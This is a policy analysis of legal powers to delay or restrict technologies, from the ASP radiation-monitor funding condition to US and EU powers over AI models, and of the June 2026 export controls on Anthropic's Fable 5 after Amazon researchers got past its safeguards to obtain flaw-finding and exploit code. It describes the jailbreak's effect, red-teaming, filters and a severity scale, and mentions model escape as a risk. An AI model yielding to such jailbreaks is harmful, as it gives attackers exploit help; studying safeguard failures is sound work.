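An agency can limit where people use a technology, how many units it buys and who has access, or require that certain safeguards stay on. AI developers have used safeguards this way when their own tests were inconclusive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections. Its tests had not definitively shown that the model had reached the company's threshold for dangerous capability, but Anthropic could not rule out that further testing would. Ziosi and colleagues also list gradual release, access for selected users, and hosted access, in which the model stays on the developer's computers.

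All these measures assume that a smaller release does less harm. Suppose the agency approves a trial of the earlier product, which has a 10% chance of being unsafe, at a tenth of full scale. If gains and losses both shrink to a tenth, the trial loses 2.8 units on average. This is a smaller loss than the retest involves, and what the agency learns may justify it. But if an unsafe product can do its full damage even in a small trial, the expected result is 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −92.8 units. This is far worse than approving the product outright, because the agency takes the whole risk for a tenth of the benefit.

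Limiting a trial to a few users doesn't contain harm that can spread beyond them. Carpenter cites the potential for AI risks to spread as another reason drug-style approval may fit AI badly. If a developer lets 100 people download a model, any of them can copy and share it, so the limit may last only a day. With hosted access, the developer can cut users off but can't undo a cyber-attack that one of them has already carried out or retrieve dangerous instructions that someone has saved.

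Irreversible harm is a problem even if it stays within the trial. If a portal at a port misses a bomb, removing the portal afterward won't undo the bomb's entry. If a single failure would be intolerable, the agency needs a second barrier that works without the new technology, such as the old monitor. If no such barrier exists, the agency should either retest the technology or refuse to approve it.

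## Choosing the legal means of holding a technology back

An official needs a legal power to delay, limit or refuse a technology. Some powers allow action on a suspicion, while others require proof of imminent disaster, so a disputed test result may be enough to use one power but not another. The official should also check who can start the restriction, what ends it, and whether the developer can appeal.

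Congress held back the ASP with one of the simplest means, a funding condition.

### The ASP spending laws

DNDO awarded the ASP contracts in July 2006. Less than three months later, Congress put a funding condition into the department's spending law for 2007. It renewed the condition for each of the next three years and tightened it twice, according to the Congressional Research Service.

| Law signed | Money covered | What had to happen before full-scale purchase |
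|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | Fiscal year 2007 | The Secretary certifies a "significant increase in operational effectiveness" |
| December 2007 | Fiscal year 2008 | The Secretary consults the National Academies, then certifies the ASP separately for primary and secondary screening |
| September 2008 | Fiscal year 2009 | The same |
| October 2009 | Money under the same budget heading in this law "or any other Act" | The same |

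The Secretary had to consult the National Academies but did not have to agree with them. Even so, the requirement gave scientists with no stake in the purchase a chance to review the test plans. Because primary and secondary screening needed separate certifications, good results in secondary screening could not make up for a weak case for primary screening. The last change closed a possible loophole, since each earlier law had restricted only the money it provided.

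The condition applied only to full-scale purchase, so DNDO could go on testing and could buy a few early machines. It set no deadline and did not specify what evidence the Secretary needed to certify the ASP. It also made no provision for a Secretary who concluded that the ASP had failed. Refusing to certify would only leave the existing bar on full-scale purchase in place.

The department postponed certification several times. In June 2009 DNDO still had about $78 million of uncommitted purchase money from the previous three years. That would have made a request for more hard to justify, and DNDO made none for 2010 or 2011.

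### How the programme ended

After the ASP failed its first trial at working ports in early 2009, engineers raised its alarm thresholds. In the second trial, that July and August, it sent about 70% fewer trucks to secondary screening than the PVT monitors did, according to the GAO's 2013 review. The department required an 80% reduction. Most of the remaining referrals were false alarms for material that could fuel a nuclear weapon, and each one required officers to search the cargo thoroughly. The machine also shut down once without alerting anyone. If CBP had not been running its old monitors alongside, officers would have let unscreened trucks into the country.

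DNDO's acting director said the ASP was dropped from primary screening because it missed the standard. The funding condition therefore worked, though indirectly. Congress never defined "significant", but it forced the department to write a definition, and the department kept to the number it had set.

In secondary screening, the condition might have let an unreliable machine through. The acting director said that the ASP met both of the secondary criteria "by wide margins", and that using it only for secondary screening would cost about $350 million instead of $2 billion to $3 billion. But the criteria covered correct identification and inspection time, not reliability. In the third trial, in October and November 2010, the machine sometimes would not start in the morning or could not run for a full day. Direct sunlight interfered with it, and at times its false alarms held up so many trucks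 that CBP had to suspend testing. It failed six of the ten criteria CBP had set for the trial. The spending laws lacked the check on reliability that CBP's trial provided, so a Secretary who wanted the ASP could perhaps have certified it before that trial on the two written criteria.

The department's final reason for abandoning the machine was poorly supported. In February 2011 its ASP board concluded that the machine was unsuitable for secondary screening because CBP could not hold trucks to an average of 2 miles per hour. DNDO could not show the auditors any data to support this. DNDO's acting director later told Congress that state weigh stations could hold trucks to that speed, and nobody explained why ports could not. DNDO had also run the third trial with the machines in primary mode, and later decided that secondary mode would have worked better.

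A manufacturer could have made a good case that the last trial was unfair, but the government was a customer and did not have to answer it. In October 2011 the Secretary told Congress that she was cancelling the programme. She had not certified the ASP for either use. Officials in the department's acquisition office still maintained in 2012 that she had not cancelled the programme, but a memorandum settled the point that July.

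### Who takes the blame

A funding condition appeals to legislators because they don't have to judge the science. A member of Congress who voted to kill the ASP would have had to explain why, and might have looked careless about nuclear terrorism. By voting for the condition instead, the member only asked the Secretary to confirm that the machine worked. The Secretary would then take the blame for certifying a bad machine, or for not having certified it yet if a bomb came through.

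Supporters such as John Dingell saw the condition as ordinary care with public money. DNDO argued in 2010 that it already had enough results to show a significant increase. Some critics outside government thought both sides were asking the wrong question, because a smuggler could shield the material, split it into small amounts or avoid the ports. The Congressional Research Service considered whether the department's criteria met Congress's intent, but added that Congress may have meant to leave the definition to the department. Doing so would have spared legislators a technical argument, but it also let an agency that wanted the machine help set the standard for approving it.

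A target date can rush the tests, which is the strongest complaint about certification. The spending laws set no such date, and the department itself set the June 2007 deadline that rushed DNDO's tests. In their own review of the programme, which the GAO reprinted, DNDO and CBP concluded that a schedule should be "event not calendar driven", meaning that a programme moves on only when it has met every criterion for the current phase. They also warned managers against believing in a programme so strongly that they miss early signs of trouble.

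Congress can create time pressure without setting a deadline, because money that an agency doesn't commit in time may expire. A legislator who worries that an agency will stall should set a deadline for reporting the test results but not for certification. The agency then has to show its evidence but has no reason to certify the technology early.

### Behaviour detection officers

Congress was less strict with a programme that was already running. TSA's behaviour detection officers watched airport queues for signs of stress, fear or deception and picked out passengers for extra screening. From 2007 to November 2013, when the GAO published *TSA Should Limit Future Funding for Behavior Detection Activities*, the programme cost about $900 million.

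The Department of Homeland Security had tried to validate the method in a study it completed in April 2011. The study compared passengers the officers picked with passengers selected at random. The officers were about nine times as likely as random selection to find a "high-risk" passenger, such as someone with a fraudulent document.

The GAO found that the study could not support this conclusion. The officers knew which passengers came from the random group, so they may have examined them less closely. TSA began the study at 24 airports and added 18 more over seven months later, even though the mix of passengers changes over the year. The auditors also looked at four reviews of more than 400 studies, which found that people detect deception about as well as chance, or slightly better. The GAO recommended that TSA limit spending on the programme until it had scientifically valid evidence.

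The department refused, arguing that the auditors had left out relevant research and that studies of lying are a poor guide to spotting high-risk behaviour at an airport. This is a reasonable objection to the 400 studies, but it does not resolve the flaw in the department's own study, in which the officers knew who was in which group.

The GAO then asked Congress to consider the lack of evidence when it decided on funding. Congress kept funding the programme and never imposed a bar like the one on the ASP. The number of officers fell from about 3,100 in 2013 to about 2,400 in 2016, and a law passed that year required TSA to use them for ordinary passenger and baggage screening. In 2017 the GAO reported that TSA still had no valid evidence for 28 of its 36 behavioural indicators.

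Congress treated these officers more leniently than the ASP, although the evidence for them was arguably weaker. Refusing to buy a machine leaves the ports as they were, but cutting off money for 3,000 officers would have removed people from airports, and any legislator who voted for it could expect blame after the next attack. A funding condition is therefore much easier to impose before a technology is in use.

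### What the US government can do about an AI model

Congress can't withhold federal money to stop a private company from releasing an AI model, because the company doesn't need that money for the release. The government has other means, but none was designed for this purpose.

The June 2026 order, which sets up a voluntary 30-day review, is the mildest of these legal means. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, and a draft before that would have made the review compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, stresses that the government has no veto and that developers still decide when to release their models.

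The White House order also states that it creates no enforceable rights against the government. A company therefore can't sue under the order if it thinks its model was wrongly placed above the classified threshold, or if an agency mishandles its trade secrets. To protect those secrets, it would need a separate agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model: major developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, or the review may be too short. It also warns that gathering sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems would create a target for attackers.

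Later steps in 2026 added no veto either. The accord that six technology chiefs signed with President Trump in September relies largely on voluntary measures such as internal and external audits, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In October Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". Its announced work included reaching out to AI companies, consumers and religious organisations, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

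Export controls are much stronger. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad or gives foreigners access to it, and it used these controls against Claude Fable 5. It can act quickly, without publishing a test result. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most such decisions from the usual court review of agency action, so a company's main options are to apply for a licence, ask the department to reconsider, or argue that the decision was unconstitutional. The controls are a poor fit for some dangers. They concern foreign access, but an American criminal can misuse a model too, and they generally don't cover software that its developer has already published.

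The government can also refuse to buy a technology. The Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued to overturn the label. The case was unresolved when the June order appeared. A company with such a label can still sell to everyone else, but it can lose far more than the government's own orders because contractors must also stop using the product. WilmerHale expects that terms from the voluntary order may appear in procurement standards and contracts.

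Procurement is also easy to misuse. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that giving officials a say over who gets early access to models could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Supply-chain labels could be misused in the same way. An official who excludes a product because of a disputed test should put the test, the standard and the reasons in writing, so that a court can judge whether the product was excluded for safety or to punish the company.

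### European and state powers

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers written for AI models. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts. It can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market. If the developer doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

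The Act does not require the Commission's approval before release, so a disputed result normally leaves the model on sale here too. The evidence the Commission needs depends on the remedy. To require measures against a risk, it needs an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, roughly one that could affect the EU market or public on a large scale. Oddly, the wording applies that test to this milder remedy but requires only that restriction or withdrawal be necessary and appropriate. A developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which would probably expect at least as much evidence for the harsher remedy.

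American states mostly rely on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. They must also disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but the Act does not require an audit. An audit law would give the public a second opinion on a disputed result, although the auditor couldn't stop a release unless the law attached a consequence to a bad report.

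The existing powers differ more in who can contest them than in who can start them:

| Means | Who starts it | Evidence needed | How the developer can contest it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding condition, as with the ASP | Congress | None to impose it | By lobbying; a seller has no right to a sale | Certification, repeal or the law's expiry |
| June 2026 order | The developer, by volunteering | A classified cyber benchmark | By leaving the scheme | Within 30 days |
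| Export controls | Commerce Department | A judgement about security or foreign policy | Licence application, or a narrow court challenge | A licence, or the department lifts the control |
| Supply-chain label | Defense Department | A finding of risk | Lawsuit | The department or a court removes it |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Varies with the remedy | EU courts | The Commission is satisfied, or a court overturns the decision |

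### Bills that would let the government stop a release

Several bills before Congress in 2026 would give the US government direct power over releases. They differ on how sure the government must be before it acts.

The American AI Security Act, a bill that Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November, requires no sign of danger to start a review. Developers would give the National Security Agency access to each covered model before its first release and again after substantial changes. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological dangers, MeriTalk reports. Such a hold suits a disputed result because it gives the two sides time to run another test. But the review has to keep up with the industry. If a company substantially changed its model every six weeks, a 60-day review would outlast each version.

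The FRONTIER Act, introduced by Jay Obernolte, would require far more. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model, even one used only inside a company, on finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Ted Lieu's proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown once an AI system has caused certain catastrophic incidents, when the dispute over its test results would hardly matter.

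Anthropic, the developer of Fable 5, has circulated its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would let only the Commerce Department seek to block a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber-attack or the model's escape from its developer's control. All other federal agencies would lose any power to suspend a model.

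A judge is a better safeguard against political pressure than a promise of restraint from the department. But few test results could meet this standard on their own. UK AISI can show that a model takes over a simulated network in all 12 attempts. To link that result to $1 billion of damage, an official must also estimate who would use the model, against whom, and how well the victims would defend themselves. The company's lawyers could dispute each estimate even if they accepted the test result. Anthropic also has an interest in making suspension difficult, although that doesn't make its threshold wrong.

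Other proposals would hold back whole classes of models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research and to break into secured systems. Testers already disagree about how to measure such abilities, so a ban based on them would make test results more important and probably more bitterly disputed.

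Longer restrictions should require stronger evidence. A law could let an official impose a 30-day hold based on a credible test result, even a disputed one, but require a judge's approval and stronger evidence for anything longer. The official could then act before the dispute was over, but could not leave the dispute unresolved indefinitely. According to their summaries, none of these bills combines the two steps.

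### Would a licensing law be constitutional?

A law requiring companies to get permission before releasing a model would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. US courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, a government bar on speech before it happens. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government argued that publication would harm national security.

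Opponents of licensing argue that a model is software and that code can be speech. Their best precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), in which an appeals panel struck down export licensing for encryption source code because it found that officials had too much discretion and applicants had no assurance of prompt court review. But the court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, so the opinion is not binding. The government then relaxed its rules.

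Defenders reply that the government may regulate what code does. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech but said its practical function could justify regulation. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. On this view, a licence that depends on whether a model can break into a power company's network is more like a licence for an aircraft than one for a newspaper.

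The defenders probably have the better argument when a company sells access to a model that runs on the company's own servers. The opponents have a stronger case when a researcher wants to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because this looks more like publishing source code. Courts have not yet settled whether a model's answers are speech. In 2025, at an early stage of one case, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that a chatbot's output was speech.

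If a court did treat licensing as prior restraint, the outcome could depend on the licensing procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a film censorship board, the Supreme Court allowed a licensing scheme only if any hold before court review was brief, the censor had to go to court to extend it, and the court ruled promptly. The American AI Security Act's time limit would help it meet the first condition, and Anthropic's draft, which puts the burden of going to court on the government, would help meet the second. An emergency order that a Secretary could issue alone and leave in place would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge.

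The president would also need legal authority to impose licensing without Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills because no law allowed it. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court has also required clear authority from Congress when an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance. A company could cite that case against an administration that used export controls as a general system for approving domestic releases.

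A secret standard would also cause problems in a compulsory scheme. People must be able to find out what a law requires of them, and a developer could fairly object to a penalty for crossing a threshold it was not allowed to see. The June order avoids this objection only because it is voluntary.

The ASP condition raised none of these difficulties, since nobody has a constitutional right to sell the government a radiation monitor. But under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can't give itself or one of its committees the power to veto an official's decision without passing a new law. Congress could therefore require the Secretary to certify the ASP, but it could not let a committee cancel the certificate by vote.

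### What could pass in 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) give them at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The proposed federal legislation is still changing. Lori Trahan, who worked on the FRONTIER Act with Obernolte, was rewriting it in November and might go ahead without him. State laws may be one of their disagreements. Their joint draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026). Trahan's new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. Senate negotiators were working on another draft, which would let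 the federal government block unsafe models and would also displace state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A federal law that displaced state rules but set a very high bar for blocking a model could leave officials with less information than they have now, because they would lose the reports that state laws require from developers.

Trump has resisted measures that might slow the industry. With 56 senators, the Democrats are four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate on a bill and 11 short of the 67 needed to override a veto. A general licensing law therefore looks unlikely before 2029 unless many Republicans support it or the president changes his mind.

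A funding condition has better prospects, because Congress must pass spending bills every year and presidents seldom veto an entire bill over one clause. Congress could, for example, bar agencies from buying any frontier model until a named official certified that a government body had tested it with its safeguards both on and off. Everyone else could still buy the model, but the government would have to produce a test result with an official's name on it, and this time legislators could write the standard into the clause.

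## A disputed result in practice: the suspension of two AI models in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same AI model. Claude Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards, which passed risky questions about cybersecurity or biology to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted organisations for defending computer systems. Three days later the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on both, after Amazon reported a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards. The controls lasted 18 days, and the two sides never agreed in public on what Amazon had found.

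### From release to recall

*The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reconstructs how the warning reached the government. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, found a jailbreak while testing Fable 5, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Two people familiar with Amazon gave that account. Another source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. If so, the government had in effect commissioned an informal check.

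Officials spent much of the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls and argued that officials had misunderstood the problem. The government then gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including its own employees, wherever they lived. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

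On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes his letter, which extended this permission to the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What Amazon found

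Most of what the public knows about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic and from one outside expert who read it. Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the researchers found a way to prompt the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

Anthropic's main defence was that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

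Anthropic also argued that the jailbreak was narrow, meaning that it unlocked one kind of behaviour rather than the wide range a universal jailbreak would. The company says it sets its filters to block many harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so a narrow jailbreak often lets through only harmless ones. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and others had helped it attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and it says nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

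In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the directive, Anthropic complained that officials had given it only "verbal evidence". It had more evidence than the government supplied, since it also wrote that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order. At the time, it described the findings as a few known, minor flaws and did not mention the exploit code.

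Katie Moussouris, a security expert who has given technical advice on an international export control agreement, read the research after Anthropic sent her a copy. She wrote that it showed ordinary defensive work and was "not a guardrail bypass", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. But by her own account, Fable 5 refused the request at first and the researchers found a way to get further, which many people would call a jailbreak. Her stronger argument is that the model produced nothing especially dangerous.

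Anthropic's own rules complicate its defence a little. After the controls ended, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's filters should stop, which includes developing exploits. If the code in Amazon's report counts as an exploit, the filters failed to block something on that list, even though weaker models could have written the same code.

The government has not published its own technical account. Officials spoke to reporters mostly about Anthropic's behavior. A senior official said the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem had damaged trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (NDTV, *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*). David Sacks, formerly the president's AI czar, wrote that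 Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak (Tom's Hardware), but he was passing on what others had told him. These claims, even if true, don't show how dangerous the jailbreak was.

A more serious claim rests on one unnamed source. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China, and later summaries differ on what the group allegedly did. Financial Express writes that the group may have used the same jailbreak as Amazon. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, writes that the group had reportedly gained access to Mythos and that officials feared it might copy the model's abilities. Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter. Classified evidence may exist, but a reviewer who has not seen any should give the claim very little weight.

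### Was the process sound?

The earlier steps give an official six things to look for, and the government had few of them when it acted.

| Check | When the controls began | When they ended |
|---|---|---|
| A standard set in advance | None published | None published |
| A repeatable test | Amazon's report, which Anthropic could examine but the public could not | The same, plus Anthropic's tests of a new filter |
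| A baseline of other models | None known from the government | Anthropic's comparison |
| An independent tester | CAISI had apparently tested the model, with little effect on the decision | CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, but only Anthropic reported its opinion |
| Written reasons | A letter without details of the security concern | A letter citing Anthropic's commitments |
| A condition for release | A demand to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model | Already met, though the department could bring the controls back |

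Amazon's result was credible but incomplete. Amazon, a big investor in Anthropic, had little to gain from reporting a flaw in Anthropic's product, and Anthropic did not deny that the technique worked. The largest gap was the lack of a comparison with other models. A government laboratory could probably have tried the same code on half a dozen of them within a day or two, and officials would then have known whether Fable 5 gave attackers anything they didn't already have.

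Moussouris was less independent than she might seem, because Anthropic chose her and gave her the research. Officials may have objected to her politics instead. Fortune (2026) reports that an unnamed source told Axios the administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat". Her politics have no bearing on whether she described the research correctly, and a second reader not chosen by Anthropic could have checked her description.

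CAISI was the obvious body to settle the dispute. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and that its head, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday. By then the controls were in force. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers later tested both the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the original safeguards, the case for the suspension looks much weaker. But because of the halt on CAISI's publications, the public knows of this assessment only from Anthropic, whose product was being tested.

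### The case for acting at once

Anthropic had said that models of the Mythos class were too good at hacking for public release. Fable 5 was fit for sale only if its safeguards held, and an outside team got past one of them within about two days. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues more generally that if users can easily jailbreak the safeguards, the model could pose a risk that would prompt a government to intervene in any other technology.

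How worried an official should be depends on how common such jailbreaks are. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that by January, after 198,000 attempts on one of Anthropic's defences, testers had found narrower jailbreaks but no universal one. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a model's safeguards are badly flawed. If testers eventually find a narrow jailbreak in 95% of badly flawed models and 80% of sound ones, finding one raises that chance only to about 12%.

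The speed of the discovery is stronger evidence. If testers make such a discovery within two days in 60% of flawed models but only 20% of sound ones, the chance that the model is flawed rises to 25%. These percentages are invented, and nobody has published real ones. Still, the best evidence officials had was probably how quickly Amazon succeeded, rather than what it got out of the model.

Waiting also risked irreversible harm. A short suspension did fairly little harm to Fable 5's customers, because they had managed without it until 9 June and could still use Anthropic's other models. Hoefer, who sees merit on both sides, writes that a government that waits for proof that a model's abilities are really new may act too late to matter.

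### The security experts' letter

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, SC Media reports. If an attacker could get the same help from GPT-5.5 or Kimi, withdrawing Fable 5 would barely hinder the attacker but would take a useful tool away from the people repairing the software.

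The phrase "not uniquely good" is too strong. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos himself says that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn findings like Amazon's into fully autonomous attacks. The letter is therefore persuasive about what Amazon obtained from Fable 5, but it doesn't cover a jailbreak that would unlock everything the underlying model can do, although nobody had shown that one existed. Many of the signatories presumably wanted these models for their own work, which is a reason to check their comparison but not to dismiss it.

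They also asked for open enforcement with "appropriate time given to remediate", according to Defense One (2026). Ninety minutes was plainly too short to train and test a new filter. Fable 5 could already pass requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic could perhaps have used a narrower stopgap and sent every request to look for software flaws there while testers compared the models. That would have frustrated programmers for a week or two, but everyone else would have kept Fable 5. Public accounts of the talks do not mention anyone proposing this.

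The order was also poorly targeted. Amazon's finding concerned Fable 5's safeguards, yet the controls also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and was available only to vetted partners. The Record notes that GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 faced no comparable restrictions, although Anthropic said the same technique worked on them. In August, five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) warned the administration that unpredictable restrictions could push customers towards Chinese models. They mentioned that one Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the suspension, but this is weak evidence at best because share prices move for many reasons.

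A suspension of a few days was defensible, given how little officials knew and how much harm a real flaw in the safeguards could have done. The remaining two weeks are harder to defend, because Anthropic had claimed on the first evening that other models could do the same things, and the government could have tested that claim and published the result long before the end of June.

### What ended the suspension

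Anthropic trained a new filter that, by the company's own measurement, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic did not say how many attempts it measured. The filter also stops more harmless programming requests, much as a more sensitive portal stops more trucks full of tiles.

The company also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, lend staff and computing power for testing, and report serious jailbreaks quickly. In a letter seen by Reuters and quoted in iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models*, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change". The first condition is reasonably clear, but the second could cover almost anything.

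Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The draft runs from 0, for information only, to 4, critical, with each level several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of target or attack it works on
- how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack
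- how easily an attacker could find out about it

The total determines the level, which assessors may raise but not lower. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, they stop at the first question and score it 0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner can detect it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would also score 0.

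A scale like this would have given the two sides something definite to argue about on 12 June, but its first question presupposes an answer to their main disagreement. Hoefer distinguishes between governments that restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do and those that restrict any model with a sensitive ability. Anthropic's scale takes the first approach. That suits a company defending a product when rival products can do the same things, but it may also be the right policy, since the second approach could restrict nearly every frontier model.

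Another drawback of measuring against existing tools is that once several companies have released models that write the same exploit, a jailbreak that extracts it from any of them scores 0, even though those models together have made the exploit easy to get. The draft also doesn't specify what a government should do at each level, so it doesn't provide what Hoefer found missing, a published rule for which findings lead to which restrictions.

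### Why the lifting settled nothing

Both sides' accounts fit the outcome. If the original safeguards were too weak, the government was right to demand a repair and to lift the controls once the repair was made. If they were strong enough, Anthropic made a small repair and some promises to get its product back on the market, as most companies losing sales would. Anthropic had good reason to build the new filter either way. The timing of the decision to lift the controls may also have had little to do with the evidence, since Transformer reports that Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

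*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports Lutnick's announcement that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The word "approve" is odd because the government's own June order disclaimed any power to require permits. Anthropic was still saying that no model could be completely jailbreak-proof, so the department must have accepted some remaining risk, but it did not say how much. A clean record after July would not vindicate Anthropic, because users were by then running a version with an extra filter.

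Outsiders would learn much more from three documents than from the lifting of the suspension: Amazon's report with the technique removed, the letter of 12 June, and CAISI's results for the original safeguards. The senators made a broader request, giving the administration 30 days to explain how it would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a fixable weakness or an unacceptable capability, and how a company could submit evidence in reply.

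### The delay of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly reopened Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that it was delaying the public release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Only a small group of customers, whom the administration approved case by case, could use it. Kundu's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* traces the request to concerns in the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology. The criteria for approving customers were unclear. OpenAI sent the government a list and received feedback, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July.

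This time the government did not cite a jailbreak, or any other test result that an outsider could dispute. The published evidence came from OpenAI, which reports in Telegraph India's *Sol searching* that the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, found flaws in two web browsers but did not build a complete working attack on its own under the conditions tested. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. It conceded that benchmarks can't cover every way people might use a model, and gave this as one reason for a gradual release.

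The delay probably did less harm than the suspension, because hardly anyone had built GPT-5.6 into their work yet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". His objection has some force, since choosing customers gives officials power over competition that testing does not.

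A request is also harder to contest than an order. Anthropic could have applied for a licence or gone to court on narrow grounds, but a company that agrees to a request has no decision to appeal. OpenAI agreed two weeks after the government forced a rival's product off the market, so its consent may not have been entirely free. The White House finished its framework for reviewing new models only around 1 August, so neither company could have known beforehand what would satisfy the government.

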